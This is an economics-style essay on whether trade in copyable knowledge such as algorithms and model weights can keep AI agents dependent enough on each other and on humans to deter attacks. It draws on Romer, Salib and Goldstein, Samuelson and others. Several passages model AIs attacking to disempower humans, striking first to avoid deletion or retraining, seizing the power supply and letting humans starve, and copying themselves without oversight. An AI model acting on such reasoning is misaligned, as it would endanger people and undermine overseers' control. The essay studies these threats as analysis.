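# Trade in copyable knowledge and whether it can keep AI agents dependent on one another

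## Copyable goods and the claim that trade keeps the peace

Political writers have argued since the eighteenth century that countries which trade with each other have a reason to avoid war, because war would cut off trade that both want to keep. The argument suits goods that buyers use up and must buy again. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can make and keep bargains, for itself or for a principal (the person or firm it acts for). Such an agent must keep buying electricity, but it needs to buy a better algorithm only once, because it then has a copy that works whether or not the seller still exists.

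AI agents could trade mostly in copyable goods like the algorithm. Whether that trade would give the agents a reason not to attack each other depends first on how such goods differ from electricity.

### Rival and nonrival goods

The usual vocabulary for copyable goods comes from the theory of economic growth. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) sorts goods by two attributes borrowed from public finance, rivalry and excludability. Only one party at a time can use a rival good, such as a chip-hour, a kilowatt-hour or a tonne of copper. A party can use a nonrival good, such as a design, a proof or a program, without leaving less for others. A good is excludable to the degree that its holder can keep others from using it. For Romer, rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and law. A program's code, for example, becomes excludable if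 the law forbids copying it or the seller encrypts it.

A good can have one attribute without the other. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival, but keeping strangers out of it costs too much to be worthwhile. The advances in solid-state physics that led to the transistor are nonrival, and nobody can keep others from using them. An idea can also be nonrival and still be secret. Romer, in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (1990), took his examples of this from newspapers. Two former Du Pont employees had threatened to reveal how the company made Lycra, and had asked for $10 million. Another firm had used illicitly acquired drawings and metallurgical formulas to make replacement blades for General Electric's turbines, whose design General Electric valued at more than $200 million. Romer found it odd that the victims of these thefts kept the use of what the thieves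 took. General Electric could still make its blades, and had lost only its control over who else could make them.

"For a rival good, possession ensures excludability," Romer wrote. Possessing copper keeps it from everyone else, but possessing a design does not, so its holder must rely on secrecy, law or encryption. Selling the design weakens the secrecy, because the buyer then knows it too.

Nonrivalry also gives knowledge an unusual cost structure. Romer imagined a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a disk drive, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make twice as many, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need a second design. In symbols, let X stand for the rival inputs, A for the nonrival ones, F for output and λ for any number above 1. Multiplying the rival inputs alone multiplies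 output by the same number:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

If a better design also raises output, then multiplying everything raises output more than in proportion:

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

A firm that sold its drives at marginal cost (the cost of making one more) would therefore earn enough to pay for the factory and the workers, but not for the design. Anyone who develops knowledge for profit has to charge more than a copy costs to make, which is possible only while buyers can't get a copy for less elsewhere. Sellers of ideas need at least partial excludability, and a buyer with its own copy threatens that because it could supply others.

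### The commercial-peace argument

In the simplest version of the argument, two parties gain from trading with each other and expect to keep gaining. If one attacks, the trade stops, so the attacker loses its future gains from trade as well as whatever it loses in the fighting. Whether these losses are large enough to make peace the better choice depends on what the attacker would win and how much it cares about later gains.

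In Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu wrote that two nations that trade with each other become "reciprocally dependent", since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. In the First Supplement to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant expected the spirit of commerce to take hold of every state sooner or later and push it towards peace "without any moral urge". Neither argument requires the partners to like each other. Montesquieu thought that commerce united nations but not individuals, and that people in thoroughly commercial countries do even the smallest kindnesses for money.

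Political scientists have since described a second way trade can lead to peace. A state that is willing to give up valuable trade in a dispute shows how determined it is, so its opponent can better judge when to yield. Yuleng Zeng's course notes, *Commercial Peace*, present this signalling account alongside the older one about lost trade, and Zeng argues that the two operate together. Both depend on how much a party would lose if the trade ended. If it would lose nothing, the trade gives it no reason to avoid conflict, and its willingness to end the trade does not show determination.

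### Why the volume of trade is a poor guide

Dependence is what a party would lose, after adjusting as well as it can, if the relationship ended today. Interdependence is dependence that runs in both directions. A large volume of trade does not by itself show dependence, because a party can buy a great deal from a seller it could replace next week. The relevant measure is the exit cost, which is the cost of leaving the relationship, including the cost of finding or building a substitute.

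Soybeans show the difference. They were the largest American farm export to China in 2024, at $12.84 billion, according to *China*, a country profile from the US Department of Agriculture's Foreign Agricultural Service. During the trade war that followed, China avoided American soybeans for much of 2025, and sales for the year fell to $3 billion, Capital Press reported in *U.S. farm exports fall in ’25 as sales to China drop* (2026).

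China did not run short. It imported 111.83 million tonnes of soybeans in 2025, which was a record and 6.5% more than the year before, by the customs figures in Farm Policy News' *China Turning to Brazil Soybeans After Meeting US Purchase Pledge* (2026). Brazil's share of those imports rose from 71% to 73.6%, S&P Global reported. Nor did the substitute cost more, at least by the end of the year. On 18 November, Brazilian beans for December shipment cost $507.90 a tonne including freight to China and before tariffs, against $510.50 to $516.90 for American beans. At those prices an importer cut off from American supply lost nothing, so long as Brazil had beans to ship. (Importers may well have paid more in the second and third quarters, when the dispute escalated and they rushed to buy South American cargoes early.)

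The sellers came off worse. Gains in other commodities and other countries made up part of the loss, and total American farm exports fell by only 3%. But Farm Bureau, the American farmers' organisation, listed weaker export demand among the causes of low crop prices that were cutting into farm revenue. American growers seem to have depended on Chinese buyers more than the buyers depended on them. Sales have since recovered. *US Soybean Exports Gain Ground as Wheat Sales Lag* (Good, 2026) reports that American sales to China for the new season had reached about 10.6 million tonnes by 26 November 2026, slightly above the five-year average for that date. Brazil still dominates the market, and the recovery doesn't suggest that Chinese importers need American beans more than they did in 2025.

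The opposite case is a small trade that a buyer would struggle to replace. The US Geological Survey estimates in *Rare Earths* (2025) that the United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than a seventieth of the value of the soybean trade. Yet the agency's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026) shows that all the terbium, holmium and lutetium compounds and metals the country imported from 2021 to 2024 came from China. This does not prove dependence, since some users could perhaps manage without these materials, but those who could not would have to wait for someone to open another supply.

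Dependence also has a drawback, which economists call hold-up. After one party has invested or disclosed information, the other uses its stronger position to pay less than expected. A power company that has built a line to a single customer is vulnerable to this, as is an inventor who has shown a buyer a design before being paid.

### What an economy of AI agents would be

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, 2025) describes systems that take a general instruction, such as to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, and then plan and carry out the work themselves, including the transactions. Such agents can shop for people, set prices, bargain with each other and do the work inside firms. In an economy of AI agents, they would do much of the buying, selling and producing. Most would presumably act for a person or a company, but some might trade in their own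 name, since Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of legal personhood for agents, with assets that a court could seize.

Knowledge could matter a lot in such an economy, because so much of what makes an agent useful is a file. Romer argued in 1990 that a design is nonrival but the ability to add is not, because that ability is attached to a human body. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. An AI agent's ability to add lies in its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them, and the second agent needs no training. So a skill that is rival among humans becomes nonrival among AI agents, although running the copy still takes a chip and electricity, which are rival.

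Hadfield and Koh give examples of how easily this sort of knowledge spreads. Some developers release "open weight" models, which users can download in full and modify. A firm that improves one agent can copy the improvement to all its others. Artificial agents can also pass information to each other almost instantly, whereas human experts know more than they can put into words. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling costs of organisation cause an economy to shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones spread across many industries. Such a shift would leave fewer separate parties to depend on one another.

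Owners can still withhold copyable goods, however. Private firms train the most advanced models in considerable secrecy, so the weights of those models are nonrival and excludable, much as Du Pont's process was. It is less clear how well AI agents could exclude each other. Excludability comes partly from law, and courts, contracts and identity records are designed for people. According to Hadfield and Koh, the identity and registration systems that AI agents would need do not yet exist. An agent that cannot sue a buyer for passing on its code must rely on encryption or keep the code to itself.

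Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what goals an AI agent has ended up with. This makes the commercial-peace argument attractive, because Kant's version assumes only that the parties are self-interested. But the threat of losing trade will influence an agent only if it values what trade brings it.

### Does copying remove the reason to trade?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, has argued that copying undermines trade. He was responding to Tyler Cowen, Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett, whom he disagreed with and who by his account expect AIs to respect the existing legal order because they can gain from trading with humans. In his view, trade and specialisation matter when many individuals have different skills and resources and only a limited ability to transfer skills. A human carpenter, for example, cannot load a surgeon's training into his own head, so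 he pays the surgeon. But AIs can copy, share and merge their weights. Oldenziel therefore guessed, with question marks against nearly every item, that a society of AIs would show little specialisation and high centralisation, and might amount to a single sovereign individual.

Barnett replied in the same thread that this misdescribed his view. He expects humans who do not upgrade themselves to become economically obsolete and to hold a shrinking share of wealth and power, but he expects this to happen peacefully, through a series of fundamental legal reforms to include non-human minds. He argued that trade would continue because people can trade anything they own. Retired people already do this, mostly exchanging property and government benefits rather than labour for what they consume. Oldenziel also asked him how many different AIs there would be. Barnett answered that it depends on how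 one counts, because AIs that share information so easily will be less distinct from one another than humans are. He compared this to deciding whether to count ants or colonies.

Barnett's reply shows that trade can continue when the parties no longer differ in skill, but it gives less support to the claim that trade keeps the peace. A pensioner is safe because the law protects her savings. The shops' need for her business adds little to her safety. If humans or weaker AIs end up in her position, their safety will depend on the legal system, and so will their trade.

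Oldenziel's argument also has a gap, because his condition mentions both skills and resources, but copying equalises only skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Point of Trade* removes the reasons for trade one at a time. Suppose that everyone has the same tastes and inborn talents, switches between tasks at no cost and can teleport to the iron mine. People would still trade, because practice makes some of them better at their jobs. The dialogue then adds free downloads of expertise, and the speakers agree that trade no longer has a point. Yudkowsky partly retracted this in a later note, where he wrote that two more reasons remain and left readers to find them. Commenters suggested economies of scale, among other things, and one objected that people who can share expertise for free may still choose not to.

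Copies of a single AI model nearly meet the assumptions about talent and expertise. But they cannot teleport to the mine, and an agent with a valuable method may well decline to share it.

Nonrivalry even creates a reason to trade that Oldenziel left out. In the classical theory, two identical countries gain nothing from trading with each other, but Romer pointed out that they can gain a great deal by exchanging ideas, because engineers working in isolation solve every problem twice when half of them could be working on something new. Identical AI agents could divide up research in the same way. But once an agent has a copy of its partner's latest result, it can use that result indefinitely, and it needs the partner only for results that do not exist yet. Under what arrangements, if any, would AI agents that trade mainly in such knowledge stay so dependent on one another that an attacker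 would lose more than it gained?

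## How the loss of future trade can deter an attack

An agent deciding whether to attack a trading partner must weigh one large gain against many small gains from trade. Suppose trade gives the agent a gain of g in every round, where a round is the time one exchange takes. Attacking gives it A once, after subtracting what it loses by fighting, and ends the trade for good. Most agents prefer a gain now to the same gain later, so let d, the discount factor, be the value now of a gain of 1 in the next round. It ranges from 0 for an agent that cares only about the present to 1 for a perfectly patient agent.

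If the agent keeps the peace, it gets g now, then a gain worth dg today, then one worth d²g, and so on. Call the sum V. Multiplying every term by d gives the same series without its first term, so V − dV = g, and V = g/(1 − d). Peace is at least as good as attack if

g/(1 − d) ≥ A

This is the same as requiring d to be at least 1 − g/A. If an attack is worth ten rounds of trade, d must be at least 0.9, and if it is worth a thousand rounds, d must be at least 0.999. The condition has to hold for both parties, since either can start a war. It also has to hold in every later round, because an agent that gains from peace today may still attack next year if its trade is about to end.

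The discount factor d reflects both the agent's patience and the chance that the trade will continue. If there is a chance r in each round that the trade will end for an unrelated reason, such as the partner's bankruptcy, the agent should multiply its discount factor by 1 − r. An agent that doubts its partner will last long therefore behaves like an impatient one.

### Salib and Goldstein's model

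In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this reasoning to humans and AIs. They propose giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. The AIs have somewhat different goals from humans and are moderately powerful, meaning they could either win or lose a war against humans.

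Without trade, each player can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other does not attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein blame it partly on current law, under which a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. A system with its own goals can foresee this and so has a reason to attack first.

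One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans would still make the AIs work for them, but the AIs would get 1,500 from obeying and the humans 3,500. The AIs would prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and the humans would prefer it to the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AIs alone. But the right only moves value from one side to the other, so it fails when there is too little to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount would give the AIs more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000.

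The players can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack no court would remain to enforce it. Contracts for ordinary goods don't have this problem. In Daniel Filan's interview *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib gives the example of humans who sell an AI computing time in return for a cure for one kind of cancer. If either side fails to deliver, the other can still go to court.

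In the trading part of the model, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the seller gets 0. Without courts, then, nobody trades, and each player gets 1. If a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating yields only 2, while a completed exchange yields 3 to each side. That is very little next to 5,000, but the players can repeat an exchange and cannot repeat an attack. After 1,666 exchanges each player has 4,998, and the 1,667th takes the total to 5,001. The choice between attacking and trading then looks like this:

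| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and remark in a footnote that including it would generally just require more rounds of trade. That is true only if the players are very patient. With g at 3 and A at 5,000, the discount factor d must be at least 0.9994. At 0.9995, trade becomes worth more than attack after 3,583 rounds. At 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 today, so attack is better however long trade lasts.

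How much patience this takes depends on the length of a round. An agent that trades once a day meets the condition if it values a gain a year from now at about 80% of the same gain today. An agent that trades once a year has to value a gain a century from now at 94% of the same gain today, which few people or companies would do. Agents that complete an exchange every minute could discount tomorrow's gains by more than half and still be deterred from attacking, provided that each exchange was worth 3.

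### Something new in every round

That proviso matters most when the goods can be copied. In Salib and Goldstein's examples, humans mostly sell computing power and labour, and AIs sell cures and vaccine formulas. The AIs must keep buying computing time because it is used up, but humans need to buy a vaccine formula only once because they can reuse it. Salib and Goldstein imagine humans obtaining "one vaccine, then another, then another", but the second is worth 3 only if it prevents a different disease or works better than the first.

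Suppose that the useful vaccines run out, or that humans learn to design their own. The AIs still gain 3 from every hour of computing time they can buy, but the humans now gain nothing from selling it unless the AIs can offer something else. The humans then have no trade to lose by attacking. (If both sides can see in advance which vaccine will be the last, the trouble may start earlier.)

Salib and Goldstein recognise a similar problem with resources. Humans and AIs could gain by swapping resources until each held the ones it valued most, but the swapping would then stop, and so would the protection it gave. They therefore rest their long-run argument on human labour. An AI that is better than humans at everything may still hire them if its own chips have more valuable work to do. In their example, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers would rather pay humans to look after its servers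 than use computing time to steer robots. This would not work if the AI were short of energy instead of chips, because humans need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

The way the game counts past gains also makes peace look too attractive. An attack sets the attacker's total at 5,000, whatever it has earned before, so a player with 4,998 would gain only 2 by attacking. A real attacker would probably keep its earnings, and would have as much to gain by attacking in round 1,667 as in round 1. In the example in the paper's appendix, an attack is worth 10 and an exchange 4, so three exchanges leave each player with 12, which is more than an attack is worth. But a player who traded twice, kept the 8 it had earned and then attacked would have 18.

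The condition g/(1 − d) ≥ A avoids this problem because it includes only future gains. Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round. For trade to deter an attack, the players must therefore always expect future gains equivalent to 1,667 more exchanges, however many they have already made.

### Suspicion and power

War remains possible even when the condition holds. A player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by trading, so mutual attack is also a stable outcome in the second table. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the problem, but expect the players to cooperate because the payoffs from cooperation are so much higher.

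How much more it must pay depends on how suspicious the players are. Let q be the probability that the partner is about to attack, and let V again be the value of the trade. Trading is at least as good as attacking if

(1 − q)V ≥ (1 − q) × 5,000 + q × 1,000

A trade that barely meets the condition is a weak safeguard. If V is 5,001, a player should attack once it thinks the chance of its partner attacking is more than about one in a thousand. If V is 5,500, it can tolerate a chance of one in three, and if V is 6,000, a chance of one in two.

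Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could reduce suspicion by granting AIs rights early, while the AIs are still weak. Humans could force such AIs to work for nothing, so making contracts with them instead would mean giving up free labor. That would give the AIs more reason to trust humans than a promise would.

They concede several other limits. An AI that could defeat humans cheaply and needed nothing from them would have a large A and a g of zero, and no legal right would restrain it. Trade might also merely postpone a war while the AIs grew richer, which would make the war worse when it came. If AIs could copy themselves without oversight and coordinate with their copies, the incentives for peace might disappear. Among the remedies that Salib and Goldstein sketch are severe penalties for AIs that build up their power, and a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips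 if AIs took over. The second of these would lower A. (They add that they are not military strategists.)

### Can a rival simply demand more?

In Salib and Goldstein's model, the terms of trade are fixed. Real rivals also bargain over other things, such as territory, and each can use the other's fear of losing trade to get a better deal. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) concludes from this that the cost of lost trade generally does not prevent disputes.

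Gartzke and colleagues imagine two states that must divide $100. The proposer makes an offer, and the responder accepts it or fights. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting costs the proposer $20 and the responder between $0 and $40, but only the responder knows its exact cost. A responder with cost c expects 50 − c dollars from a war, so it accepts any offer at least that high. In their model, the proposer offers $30. Responders with costs above $20 accept and the rest fight, so the chance of war is one half.

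Now suppose that the two states also trade, and that each would lose $10 of gains if they fought. The responder should be more willing to settle, but the proposer knows this and cuts its offer to $20, so the same responders accept as before. The chance of war is still one half, and the proposer has captured the responder's gain from trade.

Gartzke and colleagues allow for an exception when war would cost a state more than it could hope to win. A responder with war costs between $50 and $90 would give up the whole $100 rather than fight. They doubt that losing trade often costs that much, except in minor disputes, and favour the signalling account instead. During the Agadir crisis of 1911, a dispute over Morocco, France and Britain withdrew funds from German banks. This set off a financial crisis, and Germany gave way without a war.

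Polachek and Xiang (2010), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War in an Incomplete Information Game*, replied that the bargaining argument rests on a mathematical error. The details are in their 2008 working paper of the same title. Even without trade, an offer of $30 is not the proposer's best choice. It gives the proposer an even chance of keeping $70 and an even chance of a war worth $30, or $50 on average. An offer of $40 would succeed three times in four, which raises the proposer's average to $52.50 and lowers the chance of war from a half to a quarter.

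The mistake matters more once the states trade, because the proposer can also lose its $10 gain from trade. If it cuts its offer to $20, it gets $60 on average. If it keeps the offer at $40, every responder accepts, and it gets $70, including the gain from trade. So it keeps the offer at $40, and the chance of war falls from a quarter to zero.

Polachek and Xiang also solve a general version. Let c₁ be the proposer's cost of war, and let b₁ and b₂ be what the proposer and the responder would lose in trade. The responder's cost of war is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the responder knows it. Without trade, the probability of war is (1 − c₁)/2. With trade, it is

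(1 − c₁ − b₁ − b₂)/2

or zero if that is negative. The proposer does take advantage of the responder's losses, but it cuts its offer by only half of b₂, because a deeper cut would make war too likely. It also raises its offer by half of b₁ to protect its own trade.

If only the responder in the $100 example gains from trade, the formula implies that the proposer cuts its offer from $40 to $35 and the chance of war falls from 25% to 12.5%. War becomes less likely even though only one side depends on trade, but that side gets a worse deal.

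Polachek and Xiang make the stronger argument about war, and they point out that the signalling account also works only if losing trade would be harmful. But their result depends on uncertainty. A proposer who knew exactly how much the responder would lose in a war would offer just enough to avoid one, with or without trade. Trade would then change only the terms of the settlement, as Gartzke and colleagues had argued.

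Worse terms of trade can also weaken the deterrent to attack. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9997 that gains 3 a round from trade values that trade at 10,000, twice the value of an attack. A partner who knew this could take half of the agent's gain from every exchange before attacking became worthwhile. The agent would then still have no reason to attack, but even slight suspicion of its partner could give it one.

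### The cost of replacing a partner

In practice, an agent that ends a trade would look for another partner, as Chinese soybean importers did in 2025, whereas the argument so far has assumed that it loses all its future gains from the trade. *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War* (Benson, Smith and Dong, 2024) therefore measures dependence by the cost of replacing a partner. In its model, two states trade and bargain over a disputed policy in each period. A state whose trade ends pays a one-time adjustment cost, *a*, which covers the search for new markets and suppliers, new contracts and new supply chains. In the paper's example, a European country that buys Russian gas may have to spend years building pipelines to switch suppliers.

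If the disputed policy is worth 1 per period, a state that goes to war can expect the following in each period:

p − c + βg − (1 − d)a

Here p is the share of the policy it expects to win, c is its cost of fighting, and β is the fraction of its trade gains that survives the war. States have often kept trading with their enemies. Multiplying the one-time cost a by 1 − d converts it into a constant loss per period.

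The state will concede more to avoid war when the adjustment cost, a, is higher, because war then looks worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an a of 2, the partner can demand an extra fifth of the disputed policy in every period. Benson and colleagues find that the two sides settle peacefully on such terms as long as a stays the same.

A state that expects its adjustment cost to rise knows it will have to make larger concessions later, so it may prefer to fight before leaving the trade becomes harder. It will do so only if the rise is so large and so close that even winning the whole dispute now would not make up for it. War must also leave enough of the trade intact. If βg is less than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, one of them ends the trade in advance and avoids the war. The states can also limit how dependent they become. Benson and colleagues think such precautions explain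 why wars of this kind are rare.

Their main historical example is Japan, which faced growing American restrictions on its imports from 1938 and expected to need South-East Asia for oil, rubber and tin. They argue that Japan foresaw this dependence and so had already decided to advance southward before the American oil embargo of August 1941. But Japan also wanted to seize the oil fields, so the case is weak evidence that dependence alone led to the war. The basic version of their model leaves out wars of conquest, though they report that their results hold in an extension that includes them.

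The cost of replacement also changes the condition for peace. Suppose that an attacker could find another partner at a one-time cost of a, and would then gain g′ per round instead of g. Peace requires

(g − g′)/(1 − d) + a ≥ A

The left side is the attacker's dependence. If the new partner is as good as the old one, the first term is zero and only the cost of switching deters an attack, however large the trade was. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attacker that could get 2 per round elsewhere at no switching cost would lose only 1 per round, so d would have to be at least 0.9998 to deter an attack. An agent can also do without a partner by working out the same ideas itself, and then a is the cost of the research.

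### A checklist

For the loss of trade to deter an attack, four things have to be true at the same time:

- The gains recur. Each party expects to need things from the other that it does not already have, or that it will use up.
- Both sides would lose. A large loss for one party does not restrain the other, and the party with less to lose can demand better terms.
- Replacement is costly. Neither party could get the same things from someone else, or make them itself, for much less than the attack would bring in.
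- Both sides are patient. They value later gains enough, and are confident enough that the trade will last, for those gains to exceed A with some room for suspicion. How large A is depends on what an attacker could actually seize, which may be quite different when most of the wealth is knowledge.

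## What happens to dependence once a copy has been handed over

Two agents, A and B, each have 12 machine-hours a day. Both want batteries and sensors but can use them only together, so they count their output in pairs. A needs 1 hour to make a battery and 3 to make a sensor. B needs 3 hours for a battery and 1 for a sensor. Their machines are identical, so the difference in hours comes entirely from their methods, which are nonrival.

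Alone, each agent spends 4 hours on a pair and makes 3 pairs a day. If A makes only batteries and B only sensors, they make 12 of each a day, and swapping 6 batteries for 6 sensors gives each agent 6 pairs. If the trade ended, each would lose 3 pairs a day, or half its income.

If they exchange methods instead of goods, each can make either item in an hour, so each makes 6 pairs alone. Each ends up with as much as it had under trade, but no more, because under trade every machine was already using the better method for whatever it made. They would now lose nothing if relations broke down.

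### When only one side learns

Suppose A learns B's sensor method while B learns nothing. Alone, A can now make 6 pairs and B can still make only 3. Together they can make 12, 3 more than they would make apart, so both can still gain from trade. But A will no longer accept 6 pairs, because it can make that many by itself. If they split the surplus of 3 equally, A gets 7.5 pairs and B gets 4.5. A then trades 4.5 batteries for 7.5 sensors, instead of 6 for 6.

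| Who knows what | A alone | B alone | A with trade | B with trade | Each loses if trade ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows its own method | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| A knows both | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Both know both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the middle row, each agent would lose 1.5 pairs a day by leaving, which is a fifth of A's income and a third of B's. The losses are equal because the agents split the gains from trade equally. If B had somehow kept the old terms, A would lose nothing by leaving and B would lose 3 pairs a day. Bargaining for better terms moves 1.5 pairs a day from B's share to A's, so A now has that much to lose by leaving.

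With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a gain repeated every day forever is worth 100 times a single day's gain. Trade therefore deters an attack worth up to 300 pairs in the first row and up to 150 in the second, but it deters no attack in the third.

The copy also makes an attack more rewarding. Suppose an attacker can seize its partner's machines, but the partner deletes its method first. Before any copying, the attacker would have 24 machine-hours a day and still need 4 for each pair, so it would make 6 pairs a day, the same as under trade. Once A knows both methods, it could make 12 pairs a day with all the machines, compared with 7.5 under trade. Even B could gain, since it would make 6 pairs a day after an attack but now gets only 4.5 from trading.

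### A partner who catches up part of the way

Trade ended in the last row because both agents now give up the same number of batteries to make a sensor. Before the exchange, A could make three batteries in the time it took to make a sensor, and B could make a third of a battery. Afterwards, each could make one. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its partner does, and an absolute advantage if it needs fewer hours. Trade requires a comparative advantage but not an absolute one, so a partner can end the trade by matching the other's trade-off between goods, even if it still needs more hours to make each of them.

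Paul Samuelson's *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004) gives an example in which the United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2, while a Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. People in both countries spend half their income on each good. Samuelson measures income as the square root of the product of the two amounts consumed. Without trade, American income per head is 0.5. With trade, the United States makes only good 1, China makes only good 2, and American income per head doubles to 1.0.

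China then learns to make good 1, which had been America's export, at 0.8 units per worker. It is still only 40% as productive as the United States in either good. But making a unit of good 2 now means giving up four units of good 1 in both countries, so neither gains by trading, and American income falls back to 0.5. Chinese income doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. The American loss lasts as long as the technologies stay the same, even though American workers are as productive as before and all have jobs.

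The result depends on which good the partner improves. If China becomes four times as productive in good 2, which it already exports, American income rises from 1.0 to 2.0. The United States would then lose 1.5 if it stopped trading, instead of 0.5. Progress makes the countries more dependent on each other if it widens the difference in their relative costs, and less dependent if it closes that difference.

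Samuelson called his two-good case overdramatic and added a third good, which both countries make at first. When China doubles its productivity in that good, it takes over all production of it. Trade grows, but American income falls by 20.63%. His figures imply that either country would have lost 37% of its income by ending trade before the change, while afterwards the United States would lose about 21% and China 50%. China became more dependent after learning to make the third good more productively because it moved more of its workers into exports and was still very inefficient at making good 1.

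These results assume that markets are competitive, capital does not move between countries, and labour is the only input. Samuelson expected the main results to hold with more inputs, goods and countries. He did not conclude that countries should restrict trade, since tariffs could do more harm than the foreign progress does.

Bitzer, Görg and Schröder (2008), in *Can trade really hurt?*, looked for the effect in industry data from 17 rich countries between 1973 and 2000. They found that when knowledge flowed out through exports or foreign investment, output in the home industry fell on average. This fall came from exports to technologically less advanced countries, particularly China. They found no evidence that exports to such countries in Asia especially hurt the United States. The results support Samuelson's mechanism but don't measure the loss of national income, because an industry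 can shrink without the country becoming poorer.

### When the giver gains

Giving away a method can also make the giver richer. Ruffin and Jones (2007), in *International Technology Transfer*, ask what happens when a country that is better than its partner at making both goods gives its methods away. Like Samuelson, they assume that labour is the only input, and in their examples people spend half their income on each good.

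If the country gives away its method for the good it imports, it always gains, because its partner then supplies that good more cheaply. If it gives away both methods, relative costs become equal, trade stops and the country loses all its gains from trade. If it gives away only the method for the good it exports, the partner takes over that good and the country switches to the other one, which it is still better at producing. Surprisingly, this may leave the country better off than before.

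Whether it is depends on how far ahead it was and on the size of the partner. Before the gift, suppose that the partner needs *x* times as many hours as the giver to make the giver's export good, and *y* times as many to make the other good, where *x* is greater than *y* and both are above 1. Let *n* be the partner's workforce divided by the giver's, and suppose that *n* is also above 1. The giver gains if

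n < y²

and it gains however large the partner is if y² > x. A giver that is far ahead in its second-best good can therefore afford to give away its best method.

In Ruffin and Jones's numerical example, *x* is 6, *y* is 4 and *n* is 4.8. The giver consumes 50 units of good 1 and 60 of good 2 before the gift, and 200 of good 1 and 50 of good 2 afterwards. By Samuelson's measure, its income rises from about 55 to 100.

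However, the gift leaves the giver in a weak position. If trade stopped, the giver could make only 50 units of each good and would lose half its income, compared with about 9% before the gift. The partner would lose nothing, because the 240 units of good 1 and 60 of good 2 that it consumes after the gift are exactly what it could make alone. An agent that judged the gift only by the effect on its own income would still give, and would then depend on a partner that did not need to trade.

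In Samuelson's example, *x* is 40, *y* is 2.5 and *n* is 10. Because *n* is greater than *y*² (6.25), by this test the United States would lose by giving China its full method for good 1. But its income would fall only to 0.79, compared with 0.5 when China caught up part of the way. The partial catch-up made relative costs equal, so trade stopped. With the full method, China would gain a comparative advantage in good 1, and trade would resume in the opposite direction.

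*The technology transfer paradox* (Jones and Ruffin, 2008) uses a version with many goods and finds that the leader can still gain after losing its best technology, for some relative sizes of the two countries. The gain requires the leader to be better at making every good. B is worse than A at making batteries, so it has no second good to switch to, and Ruffin and Jones rule out a gain for a giver in that position.

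### Selling the method instead of the goods

A seller would normally charge for a method. In *Why trade when you can transfer the technology*, Acharyya and Marjit (2023) argue that countries may do better by selling technology for a fee than by trading goods. The seller must have an absolute advantage in producing the good, and whether both sides gain depends on the sizes of the absolute and comparative advantages. The result also holds with many goods.

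Samuelson's original figures show how large the gain can be. Under trade in goods, each country has an income of 100. If the United States licensed both its methods to China and the countries stopped trading goods, American income would fall to 50 and Chinese income would rise to 500. Any fee between 50 and 400 would leave both richer than under trade in goods. The gain arises because 1,000 Chinese workers had been making good 2 by a poor method. Marjit and Beladi (2009), in *Is Trade in Technology Superior to Trade in Goods?*, conclude more generally that trade in technology produces higher world welfare.

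A and B have no such gain to share. If A buys B's method and they go on trading, A gains 1.5 pairs a day and B loses 1.5, so no fee can make both better off. They would need some other reason to deal, such as the cost of shipping or the fear that trade will break down. For instance, if some batteries and sensors broke in transit, each agent would get more by exchanging methods and making both parts itself.

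When exporting goods becomes more expensive, firms trade methods instead. *More trade less diffusion*, a study of Brazil, finds that when the country raises tariffs, foreign firms transfer technology to Brazilian firms rather than exporting products.

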